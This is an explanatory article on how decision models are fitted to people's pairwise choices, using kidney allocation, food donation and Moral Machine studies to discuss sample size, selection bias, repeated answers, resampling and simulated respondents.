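# What small preference studies can show about human values: participants, time and the limits of learned decision models

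## How a decision model is learned from people's choices

A preference study records people's choices between options to learn what they favour. Participants usually make pairwise comparisons, in which they read two short descriptions and pick one. Researchers then fit a decision model to the answers. The model is a rule that predicts which option a person or group would choose, including from pairs that nobody in the study saw. A computer system can then use this rule to help decide which patient gets a donated kidney, which charity gets surplus food, or what kind of reply a chatbot gives.

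The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out one version of the mathematics in the 1920s, and in 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that most researchers now use. AI researchers took it up much later, because software increasingly makes decisions that have no agreed right answer, and asking people seemed better than letting programmers decide. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) made that case for self-driving cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using answers from Moral Machine, a website whose visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should hit. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried something similar on a far smaller scale in *WeBuildAI*, working with the donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of 412 Food Rescue, an American nonprofit that moves donated food.

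Many preference studies are small, with a few dozen people each answering questions for less than an hour, often only once. Whether such a study can support a general claim about what people value depends on what exactly it lacks, which is hard to judge without knowing how a decision model is learned from the answers.

### From a question on the screen to a weight

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In one question, Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, has two elderly dependants, has waited five years, could work 10 hours a week afterwards and has a normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependant, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight.

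A model takes numbers as input, so each patient becomes a list of five numbers. Each number is the value of a feature, an attribute that describes an option. Four of the features are already numeric. The fifth, obesity, runs from "underweight" to "very morbidly obese", and one simple way to turn it into a number is to count steps along that scale, so that normal weight is 1 and overweight is 2.

The standard assumption is that a person attaches a weight to every feature, and that the appeal of an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Economists call that sum the option's utility:

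u(x) = β·x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₅x₅

Here x is the list of features and β (beta) is the list of weights. A positive weight means more of the feature makes the person more likely to pick the option, and a negative weight means the opposite. In an invented example, the weights are 0.10 for each year of life gained, 0.40 for each dependant, 0.25 for each year of waiting, 0.01 for each weekly hour of work, and −0.30 for each step up the obesity scale. Patient A's total is then 4.35 and Patient B's is 3.85.

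A calculator with those weights would pick A every time. People are less regular than that, particularly when the call is close, so the model turns the gap in utility into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(A − B)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. If the two patients tie, the probability is 50%. A's lead of 0.5 makes it 62%, a lead of 2 would make it 88%, and a lead of 4 would make it 98%. The formula uses only the differences between the two lists, which for this pair are +5 years of life, +1 dependant, −2 years of waiting, −20 hours of work and −1 step of obesity.

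Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, who ran a similar kidney study with many more people, write the same model the other way round, as the logarithm of the odds:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = the sum, over all features, of weight × (A's value − B's value)

In this form it is an ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences, and any statistics package can fit it. It has no constant term, because a constant would represent a preference for whichever patient was labeled A.

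Fitting starts from a guess at the weights and corrects it answer by answer. If the participant picks A, to which the model gave a probability of 62%, the prediction fell short by 0.38, and the fitting procedure changes each weight in proportion to 0.38 times the difference between A and B in that feature. The weights on life-years and dependants go up because A had more of both, and the weights on waiting, work and obesity go down because A had less of each. If the participant picks B instead, the changes go in the opposite direction and are larger, proportional to 0.62 times the difference, because the model gave B a lower probability. The procedure stops when the changes from all the answers cancel out. The resulting weights make the recorded answers, taken together, as probable as possible, so the method is called maximum likelihood.

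A single answer therefore affects the estimates of all five weights but determines none of them. The participant may have chosen A for the extra years of life or for the second dependant, and the recorded choice would be the same. Distinguishing these explanations requires a series of pairs in which the features vary in different combinations. If the series is too short, there may be no finite best-fitting weight. For example, if a participant always picks the patient with more years to gain, every increase in the weight on life-years makes the recorded answers slightly more probable, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. Researchers usually prevent this by adding a penalty on large weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty when refitting four existing sets of preference data.

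A model that adds up weighted features is somewhat more flexible than it looks. For example, a researcher who suspects that a tenth extra year of life counts for less than the first can add the square of life-years as a feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that this adds a term to the sum but changes nothing else in the method. The drawback is that the researcher has to estimate one more weight from the same answers.

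### The same model as a contest

Many papers introduce the model in what looks like a different form. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, wanted a principled way to break ties in a kidney exchange, a scheme in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every option has a positive score p, and

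P(a over b) = p_a / (p_a + p_b)

In their illustration, 100 people judge each pair among three patients, a, b and c. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. With a's score fixed at 1.00, the best fit gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40. The model predicts 64%, 71% and 59%, close to the observed shares but not equal, because two free scores cannot match these three percentages exactly.

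To see that this is the logistic model again, let each score be e raised to the option's utility, p = e^u. Then

p_a / (p_a + p_b) = e^(u_a) / (e^(u_a) + e^(u_b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_a − u_b)))

where the last step divides top and bottom by e^(u_a). With u = β·x, the gap u_a − u_b is β·(A − B), and the two formulas are one. In the illustration, the logarithm of 1.00 is 0 and the logarithm of 0.57 is −0.56, so a leads b by 0.56 in utility, and the logistic function turns 0.56 into 64%. The translation also explains why Freedman and colleagues warn that scores mean something only relative to each other. Multiplying every score by ten adds the same amount to every utility, and the gaps, which are all that count, stay where they were.

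A model can score options directly or calculate their scores from features. The kidney exchange study did both. It had eight types of patient, so direct scoring needed seven free numbers (one score is fixed at 1), while scoring through three features needed three weights. Direct scoring makes no assumption about how features add up, but it gives no prediction for patients outside these eight types, who make up almost all the patients a system meets in real use.

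Thurstone's model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. It treats the appeal of each option as varying randomly around a typical value, following a bell curve. In the form that Noothigattu and colleagues used, each option's appeal has a variance of one half, so the difference in appeal between two options has a variance of one. The probability of choosing A over B is then the area under the standard bell curve up to A's typical value minus B's. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same assumptions, except that the random variation follows a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided. The two models usually predict nearly the same choices, but the logistic weights are about 1.7 times larger, so weights from the two models can't be compared directly.

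The contest form also assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. *Whose Preferences?*, part of a set of Stanford course slides called Machine Learning from Human Preferences, gives a counterexample from peer review, in which a referee who has already read two similar papers is less keen on a third. Comparisons of isolated pairs rarely reveal this problem, but it can appear when the finished model has to rank a long list.

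### One person's model, everyone's model and a collective choice

The same procedure can fit an individual model, with weights based on one person's answers, or a pooled model, with a single list of weights based on the whole group's answers. The kidney exchange study used a pooled model, so its scores estimate how likely a randomly picked participant is to favour one patient type over another.

A collective choice is something else again. It is what a group ends up with once an aggregation rule has turned many people's preferences into one ranking or one decision. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, lay out three ways to get there: pool the raw answers and fit a single model, fit a model for each person and let the models vote, or fit a model for each person and average the weights. In the food donation study the models voted. Each participant's model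 ranked the organisations that could take a delivery, an organisation earned more points the higher it stood in a ranking, and the points, added up over all the models, produced the recommendation. (This is the Borda rule, after the eighteenth-century mathematician.)

These routes can give different results from the same answers. Suppose three people compare one pair of patients. Two slightly prefer B, each with a utility gap (A minus B) of −0.5, and the third strongly prefers A, with a gap of +2. B wins a vote by two to one, but the average gap is +0.33, which favours A. A pooled model fitted to many answers from all three would find A chosen about 55% of the time, so it would slightly favour A. Reporting that "the group prefers A" therefore depends on a choice of route, even if the choice was unintentional.

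### Four things that can be scarce

A preference study is usually called small when it has few participants. It can also have too few answers from each person, collect them on too few occasions, or test too narrow a range of options. Having enough of one of these does not make up for a shortage of another.

The studies that come up most often differ enormously on the two measures that are easiest to tabulate. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) adds to those already mentioned with the Community Alignment dataset, for which people from five countries picked the best of four chatbot replies at each turn of a conversation.

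| Study | Participants | Answers per person |
|---|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues, kidney exchange | 289 | 28 |
| Lee and colleagues, food donation | about 19 | 45 |
| Boerstler and colleagues, repeated kidney study one | 30 recruited, 19 analysed | up to 600 |
| Boerstler and colleagues, repeated kidney study two | 82 recruited, 52 analysed | up to 600 |
| Keswani and colleagues, later repeated kidney study | 1,410 took part, 404 analysed | 180 to 300 |
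| Noothigattu and colleagues, Moral Machine | 1,303,778 | about 14 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, Community Alignment | 3,603 | median 67, in a median of 26 conversations |

The food donation figures come from later work on the same data. Wojtowicz and colleagues report 19 participants, 45 comparisons each and seven features, while *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) reports 18 stakeholders and eight features, so the number of participants is given as "about 19". In the repeated kidney studies, the number of answers from each person depends on how many 60-question sessions they completed.

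The number of participants limits what researchers can conclude about a study's target population, the people its conclusion is meant to cover. If the researchers asked each of the 19 food donation participants another hundred questions, they would understand those 19 people more precisely but learn almost nothing more about the donors and volunteers they never asked.

The number of answers each person gives limits what a study can conclude about that person. Moral Machine is the largest study in the table, but it has among the fewest answers per person, at 14. Baharav and colleagues reuse its data and describe each option with 24 features, and 14 answers are too few to determine 24 weights. A pooled model can estimate those weights because it draws on more than 18 million comparisons. To fit individual models to data from the same website, Wojtowicz and colleagues kept only visitors with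 between 100 and 500 responses, so the people they studied were unusually keen.

A total of 600 answers doesn't show whether a person gave them in one long afternoon or over two weeks. The difference matters because in a single session a person answers in one mood and at one level of attention, so researchers can't separate a settled view from a passing one. Boerstler and colleagues therefore spread their questions over up to ten sessions. For the same reason, both their study and that of Keswani and colleagues repeated the same six comparisons in every session, with the order of features and patients shuffled to make the repeats harder to spot.

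The range of options limits which values a study can detect. During fitting, each answer changes a feature's weight in proportion to the difference between the two options on that feature. If the options never differ on it, the answers never change its weight, and the study contains no information about the feature however many people answer. For the kidney exchange study, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy ought to consider. Age drew 80 mentions, health-related behaviour 53, general health 44 and dependants 18. The researchers kept the top three and gave each of them two values, so that age, for instance, was either 30 or 70. That left eight patient types and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28. The eight types do not include a patient with two small children or, strictly, a patient of 50. The second study by Boerstler and colleagues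 allowed far more comparisons, 5.76 million by their count, so even 600 answers cover only about one in ten thousand and the model has to predict the rest.

Sometimes the narrowing is unintentional. Preference data for chatbots usually come from replies generated by a language model, and those replies tend to resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a Central American fruit. Across 21 models, only 15% of sets of four sampled replies contained at least one that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values. In the other 85%, a participant with traditional leanings could not express them. Asking a single model to write four replies that reflect diverse values raised the figure to 60%, with no additional participants or questions.

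### A study of twenty people

The example from here on is an invented study with round numbers. A hospital wants a scoring rule that helps rank patients for kidneys and reflects the views of its staff. Twenty staff members each answer 30 pairwise comparisons in one session. This should take under ten minutes, since participants in the kidney exchange study needed seven minutes on average for 28. The patients differ on the same five features as in the question above: years of life gained, elderly dependants, years of waiting, weekly hours of work and obesity. The researchers draw the values at random for every pair.

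Twenty people answering 30 questions each give 600 answers. A pooled model with five weights has 120 answers per weight, but the answers are not independent, because each person's 30 answers share that person's outlook. An individual model has 30 answers for five weights, or six per weight. Each person answers on only one occasion. Anything outside the five features, such as a patient's age or whether they have had a transplant before, has no weight in the model, even if the staff think it matters.

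## Choosing who takes part and how many

Before the invented hospital invites its twenty staff members, it has to name its target population, the people whose views the scoring rule should reflect. Suppose the twenty are the entire transplant committee that will apply the rule. If the rule should reflect the committee's views and all twenty answer, the study is a census. If it should reflect the views of all 2,000 people who work at the hospital, the same twenty are a 1% sample. If it should reflect the views of patients or the public, the twenty are not a sample of that population, and inviting another two hundred colleagues wouldn't change that.

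The food donation study can't be dismissed just for being small. Noothigattu and colleagues conceded that visitors to the Moral Machine website may know little about the dilemmas or give them little thought. They contrasted these visitors with the few dozen people connected with 412 Food Rescue, whom they called well informed. Their argument depends on who took part, and it works only if the target population is people with a stake in the charity.

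A sample can misrepresent its population in two ways. Sampling error comes from chance. For example, a random sample of twenty may happen to include too many people of one opinion. This error shrinks as more people take part. Selection bias arises when the way people enter the study favours some opinions over others, and adding more people in the same way doesn't reduce it.

### What twenty people can show

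Suppose the hospital draws 20 of its 2,000 staff at random and all 20 agree to take part. Twelve say that having dependants should count in a patient's favour. That is 60% of the sample, and the hospital wants to know what it implies about all 2,000 staff.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, is a good way to answer this with few people. It consists of every population share p that satisfies

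|0.60 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / 20 )

If the population's share is p, the square root is the standard error, the typical gap between a sample's share and p. About 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of p. Solving for p gives a range from 39% to 78%, so the result is compatible with anything from a clear minority to nearly four fifths of the staff.

| People drawn at random | 95% interval if 60% of them say yes | Chance of missing a 5% group altogether |
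|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 78% | 36% |
| 50 | 46% to 72% | 8% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | practically none |

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many people. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample makes up a large part of it. Twenty people out of 2,000 give almost the same interval as twenty out of two million. But if the transplant unit has only 60 staff and twenty of them answer, the interval shrinks by nearly a fifth.

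The last column of the table is about people who never appear in the data. If dialysis nurses are 5% of the staff, each random draw has a 95% chance of missing them, so a sample of twenty has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of including none. It has a 38% chance of including exactly one. Nearly three out of four such studies would therefore include at most one dialysis nurse. A study needs 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

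Small groups can also differ the most. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied how far groups account for split opinions in four sets of ratings of offensive or unsafe text. In the only set that recorded whether raters were transgender, transgender raters supplied very few of the ratings but stood out more sharply than any other group.

If the hospital knows in advance which groups it cares about, it can sample from each group separately, which is called stratified sampling. It might recruit five dialysis nurses and 15 others. For an estimate about the whole staff, each nurse then gets a weight of 0.2 and everyone else a weight of about 1.27, which restores the nurses to 5% of the total. (These survey weights are unrelated to the weights in a decision model.) The uneven weights reduce precision to about that of 16.5 equally weighted people. But the hospital hears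 from five nurses, which is enough to notice an objection, though far too few to estimate how common it is among nurses. Stratifying doesn't ensure that the sample includes a minority nobody thought to list, such as people with a particular religious view of organ donation.

### A million visitors and a biased sample

Estimates from the Moral Machine have almost no sampling error. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted their decision model to answers from 1.3 million of its visitors. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed a fuller collection of 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people. They estimated that a young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's, with a standard error of 0.08 points. They left the 95% intervals off their chart because the intervals were too narrow to see.

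Those intervals apply to another crowd arriving at the website in the same way, not to the public. In the *Reporting Summary* published alongside the paper, Rahwan (2018) describes the sample as self-selected and notes that the team did not calculate how many people it needed. Of the 586,000 visitors with available demographic details, 27% were women. Awad and colleagues report in their supplement that most users were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college.

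Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women favour some option, in a population that is half men and half women, so true support is 50%. A sample that is 70% men will give 54%. With 1.3 million people in that sample, the 95% interval is about 0.09 points either way, so the 4-point error is more than forty times the stated margin. A random sample of roughly 160 people would, on average, come equally close to the true figure.

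The estimate is easy to correct here because gender was recorded. Counting each man as 0.71 of a person and each woman as 1.67 brings it back to 50%. But this works only if the women who visit a website about driverless cars think like the women who don't, and the website's data can't show whether they do.

George Mason University's *When it comes to driverless cars, internet survey shouldn't influence policy* (2018) reports early reservations from Jesse Kirkpatrick, a researcher there, about drawing conclusions from people who chose to answer online. Awad and colleagues had already made a similar concession, writing that policymakers should not take the data as the final word on what societies prefer. They also defended the sample in several ways, some better than others.

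One defence of the sample is that recruiting representative samples in more than 200 countries and territories would have been close to impossible. That is true, and it excuses the sample, but it doesn't make the sample representative. Another defence is that the visitors resemble the internet-connected, technology-minded people who are likely to buy driverless cars first. This replaces the original target population with early buyers. That may suit a carmaker that wants to know what its early customers will accept, but the dilemmas involve pedestrians as well as buyers.

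Awad and colleagues' comparisons between groups are more persuasive. They split the 492,921 visitors who completed the demographic survey by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, one trait at a time. No split reversed any of the nine preferences they measured. Men and women both tended to spare female characters, for instance, though women did so more strongly. So correcting the sample's balance on any one of these traits would change the size of a preference but probably not its direction. Differences between countries also made sense. Visitors' answers tended to differ more from American ones the further their country's culture was from that of the United States in the World Values Survey (a correlation of 0.49).

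Some of those countries had small samples. The team included any country with at least 100 participants, and the numbers ranged from 101 to 448,125. With 101 participants, a simple percentage has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, however large the worldwide total is.

The most direct check on self-selection came from critics of the Moral Machine who were studying a different question. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) recruited samples in the United States and Britain that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. Half of the participants had to choose whom a car should kill, as on the Moral Machine website, and their answers closely matched its worldwide results. Self-selection therefore seems to have had little effect on the results for these questions in these two countries. The new samples were needed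 to show this, but they were also incomplete, because the researchers excluded 647 of about 3,000 people for failing attention checks.

Adding a third answer did change the results. The other half of the participants could also say that the car should treat both groups equally. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, the Moral Machine team objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. They noted that with more neutral wording, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 points on half of the questions. They also had data from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equality at the midpoint. In those data, strong preferences for saving young people, larger groups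 and people who obey the law remained, but a preference for high-status characters disappeared.

The sliders are weaker evidence than they appear from their number alone, because they started from positions based on each visitor's earlier choices and the people moving them were the same self-selected group. Still, both sides agreed that how a question is asked affects the answer. A larger or more representative sample doesn't remove that effect.

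### When the group supplying the answers changes

Selection bias matters more if a trained system's behavior depends on who supplied the feedback. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, using feedback from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five chatbot replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

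The researchers then trained separate copies of seven language models on ratings from one group at a time. Each side of a comparison supplied the same number of ratings, so only the source of the feedback differed. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White rather than Black participants' ratings made a 4.6-point difference, and training on women's rather than men's ratings lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. These gaps are modest but appeared consistently across the seven models.

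Ali and colleagues found considerable disagreement inside every group, so one conservative or one woman in the sample can't represent all the others. One technical decision also mattered more than any of the differences between groups. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on the majority's verdict cut it by 15.8. Another language model scored the toxicity, and its scores matched human experts' 85% of the time. The sample also had too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities. Researchers who want feedback to represent a country have to recruit for that purpose, and Ali and colleagues don't claim to have done so.

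To find out how widely people's values vary, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in five countries, with samples that matched each country by age, gender, education and region (and by race in the United States). For the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 participants across five countries, they balanced the participants by age, gender and ethnicity. This is much better than taking whoever turns up, but estimates for small subgroups are still imprecise. The dataset has an average of about 720 participants per country, so a 5% minority would have about 36 members in each, and a percentage based on 36 people has a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

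### Six hundred answers are not six hundred observations

One person's answers all reflect that person's outlook, so the thirtieth adds much less information than the first. Reporting the hospital's result as n = 600 would therefore overstate the evidence, by an amount that can be calculated.

The within-person correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how alike one person's answers are compared with answers from different people. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers' answers and 1 if the person always gives the same answer. Take some yes-or-no fact about each answer, such as whether the participant picked the patient with more years to gain, and let σ² be its variance. If one person gives m answers, the variance of their total has two parts: m variances of σ² each, and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, one for every ordered pair of answers. Together they come to

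mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the answers were independent, the variance would be only mσ². The bracket is therefore the factor by which repeated answers increase the variance, which the statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect. With 30 answers per participant and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 600 answers give about as much information as 600 / 6.8 ≈ 88 independent ones. If participants picked the patient with more years to gain 60% of the time, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Treating all 600 answers as independent would give a margin of only 4 points.

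| People | Answers each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 88 |
| 40 | 15 | 600 | 158 |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 333 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 |

If the hospital keeps its twenty participants and adds questions, the value of the data approaches, but never exceeds, that of 20 / 0.2 = 100 independent answers. To learn about a population, it is therefore better to recruit more people and ask each of them fewer questions. Modelling an individual instead requires many answers from that person. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption here, and a real study should estimate it from its own data, separately for each result it reports.

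### Resampling whole people

A design effect is convenient for a percentage but awkward for a fitted weight, or for the ranking that a model produces at the end. The bootstrap handles all of these. It treats the participants as a stand-in for the population, draws new imaginary samples from them, and measures how much the result moves. For the hospital the steps are as follows:

1. Draw twenty names at random from the twenty participants, putting each name back after drawing it, so that some people come up twice or more and others not at all.
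2. For every name drawn, take all 30 of that person's answers, and take them twice if the name came up twice.
3. Fit the model again to these 600 answers and write down the result of interest.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When researchers estimate uncertainty by resampling, the common mistake is to draw single answers instead of people. Suppose 20 participants each answer 30 questions. Twelve of them pick the patient with more years to gain in 24 questions, and the other eight do so in only nine, so the overall share is 360 out of 600, or 60%. Drawing 600 single answers gives an interval of about 56% to 64%, because almost every resample contains nearly the same mixture of answers from the two groups. Drawing 20 people gives about 49% to 71%, because some resamples contain 15 people from the first group and others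 only nine. The second interval is the appropriate one, since a new study would recruit new people.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of ignoring who gave each rating in a neighbouring field, where people rate the output of AI models. It uses DICES, a dataset in which the same 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The paper simulates two models, one that imitates the human ratings faithfully and one with 30% of its responses scrambled, and tests how well 5,000 ratings separate them. When the simulation drew a new set of raters for each conversation, the difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.019. When it kept the same raters for every conversation, the p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Ignoring who gave the ratings made the evidence look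 stronger than it was, even though the number of ratings was the same.

With twenty people, even a correct bootstrap tends to give intervals that are slightly too narrow, by roughly a tenth for a simple average. A more serious limit is that it only resamples the people who took part. If no dialysis nurse answered, none of the resamples will include one, and the interval won't show that dialysis nurses are missing.

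### A rule of thumb that counts appearances

Researchers who run choice experiments often settle the number of participants with a formula:

N ≥ 500c / (t × a)

N is the number of people, t is the number of questions each person answers, a is the number of options in each question, and c is the largest number of values that any one feature can have. If the researcher wants to know how two features interact, c is instead the largest number of combinations of values that any two features can have. The formula comes from Richard Johnson and Bryan Orme of Sawtooth Software, which makes market research tools.

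In the rule of thumb, N × t × a is the total number of options shown to participants, and dividing by c gives the number of times each value of the most finely divided feature appears. The rule requires at least 500 appearances. This is a sensible check on a questionnaire, because researchers can't estimate the effect of a value that hardly ever appears. Orme later described 500 as a minimum for researchers who can't do better and recommended 1,000. In a 2015 guide to sample sizes for health-care choice experiments, Esther de Bekker-Grob and colleagues preferred a calculation based on the size of effect a researcher hopes to detect, the certainty required and the actual set of questions. The rule of thumb leaves out the first two and only crudely summarizes the third.

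A worse problem for small studies is that the formula's minimum can be too low. Suppose the hospital gives every feature three possible values and asks each participant 30 questions, each comparing two patients. The formula then requires only 500 × 3 / (30 × 2) = 25 people. But if 15 of the 25 favour an option, the Wilson interval runs from 41% to 77%. There is also a 28% chance that the sample includes nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. And if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the study's 750 answers provide only about as much information as 110 independent ones.

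The formula also treats people and questions as interchangeable. If each participant answers 60 questions, 13 people are enough. With 250 questions each, three are enough, though three people are too few to represent a hospital. For the kidney exchange study, which had 28 questions and two values per feature, the formula gives 18 participants, whereas Freedman and colleagues used 289.

### Why one study stops at 20 raters and another reaches 100

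Recent research on rating AI output seems to offer more specific advice, but two studies that used the DICES dataset arrived at different numbers. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos concluded that about 20 raters per item are enough, while Pandita and colleagues found that 100 was best on one measure.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measured polarization, meaning whether the ratings of a comment cluster around two separate opinions instead of one. Their measure compares the second peak in a bar chart of the ratings with the highest one. They took random sets of raters, starting with three and adding one at a time, and recorded how much the measure varied from one set to the next. It varied less as raters were added, but beyond about 20 the improvement was slight.

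Pandita and colleagues asked how best to divide a fixed number of ratings between conversations and raters when the aim is to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. A total of 1,000 ratings could cover 25 conversations with 40 raters each, or ten with 100 each. When they drew new raters for every conversation, 40 raters worked best on a measure that compares the full spread of ratings. When they kept the same raters throughout, so that a strict rater was strict every time, the best number rose to 100.

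So the two studies answer different questions. The first gives each comment its own bar chart, so it doesn't matter whether the same rater is harsh from one comment to the next. In the second, a rater's harshness carries over from item to item and doesn't average out as items are added. Only adding raters reduces its effect, much as only adding people could raise the hospital study's limit of 100 independent answers. The standards differ too, since one study looked for the point where a curve flattens and the other for the cheapest way to reach statistical significance.

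Neither number should be taken as a general requirement. Pandita and colleagues tried no more than 100 raters, so the optimum may be higher. But when they scored the models only on whether they matched the most common rating, the best number was 40 under both methods. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos say they can't tell whether their figure of 20 holds beyond DICES, because they know of no other dataset with so many raters per item.

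Both figures also refer to people who judge the same item. In the kidney exchange study, 289 people judged each pair. In the Community Alignment dataset, 2,582 sets of replies have ten or more raters. The hospital draws new patients at random for every question, so only one person rates each pair and nobody can tell whether people disagree about it. It could give everyone the same five questions out of the 30, which would provide 20 raters for each.

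Having many raters doesn't help if only a few of them rate each comment. One dataset that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos examined has 17,280 raters but only about five for each comment. For many of the comments, they couldn't find any grouping of the raters that explained the disagreement. They suggest that the people whose ratings would have explained it weren't among the five.

### Simulated respondents

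If some people are missing from a study, a researcher may be tempted to have a language model answer for them. The usual method is to give the model details such as a person's age, job, politics and perhaps earlier answers, then ask it to choose as that person would. This costs very little and can produce thousands of simulated participants in an afternoon.

The best-known result in favour is from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a long social survey in each person's place. The simulated answers matched the real ones 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, but every simulation began with a two-hour interview with the person. The result is evidence that a model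 can extend what a participant has already told researchers, which doesn't help with people they never interviewed, such as the dialysis nurse whom nobody invited.

The results were less encouraging in a larger test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which compared people in an American panel with simulated versions of themselves across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. Although the simulations drew on extensive earlier data about each person, the average correlation between the real and simulated answers was only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. Accuracy was higher for people who were better educated, richer and politically moderate. This pattern makes the simulations less suitable for filling gaps in a sample, because the people who are hardest to recruit are often those the model imitates worst.

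Models that aren't assigned a persona give an even narrower range of answers. The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely expressed traditional values, and only 41% of the human participants' scores fell within the range of the models' English replies. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably widen the range of values. Adding 980 model respondents to the hospital's twenty would make the interval look like that of a study of 1,000, but any error in how the model represents hospital staff would remain in full, as the Moral Machine's surplus of young men does.

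A safer way to use simulated answers would be to simulate all 2,000 hospital staff, including the twenty who really answered, and use the real answers to correct the simulated ones. If r is the correlation between the real and simulated answers, n real participants become worth at most n / (1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.8, the twenty participants would be worth at most about 56. At 0.2, the average in the study by Peng and colleagues, they would be worth at most about 21.

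## Choosing how many questions each person answers

Extra questions matter most if the hospital wants a model of each person, perhaps to combine the models by voting or to measure how much surgeons differ.

To see how precise one person's weights can be, put every feature on a scale where the difference between two random patients has a variance of 1. If the features vary independently, the variance of a fitted weight after m answers is roughly

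1 / (m × average of p(1 − p))

where p is the person's probability of picking Patient A. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a toss-up but only 0.09 for a choice the person makes nine times out of ten, so close calls are more informative. If it averages one sixth, which corresponds to choices that go about 79 to 21, the variance is 6/m. Thirty answers then give a variance of 0.2, or a standard error of 0.45. If the true weights of the staff have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for one person is nearly as wide as the range that contains the middle two thirds of the staff.

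The formula assumes that the features vary independently. If patients with more years to gain also tend to have more dependants, the two weights are hard to estimate separately, because raising one and lowering the other hardly changes the predictions. A correlation of r between two features multiplies the variance of both weights by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.8 the factor is 2.8, so 30 answers give about as much precision as 11 would with independent features. The hospital draws its features independently, but in a set of 30 pairs, chance correlations among five features still add about 15% to the variance.

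### When a rule fits every answer

A participant who always picks the patient with more years to gain gets an infinite weight, which is one case of a general problem. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) explain that finite best-fitting weights exist only if every list of weights, other than all zeros, gets at least one answer wrong. If some list gets none wrong, statisticians call the result separation. The rule that fits may be a combination of all five features that the participant never had in mind.

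Separation can happen by chance, even when a participant tosses a coin for every pair. By Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem, a rule with five weights will fit ten coin tosses perfectly half the time, 20 about 1% of the time, and 30 about once in 19,000 attempts. Candès and Sur show that in large problems with coin-toss answers, a perfect rule almost certainly exists if there are more features than half the number of answers, and almost certainly doesn't if there are fewer.

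Real participants are more consistent than people who answer by tossing a coin, which makes separation more likely. Candès and Sur find that the number of answers per feature the fit requires grows without limit as a person's preferences get stronger. If a participant followed a weighted rule without error, the fit would produce no finite weights, whether they answered 30 questions or 3,000. Their answers would still narrow down the ratios between the weights, but not the weights' overall size.

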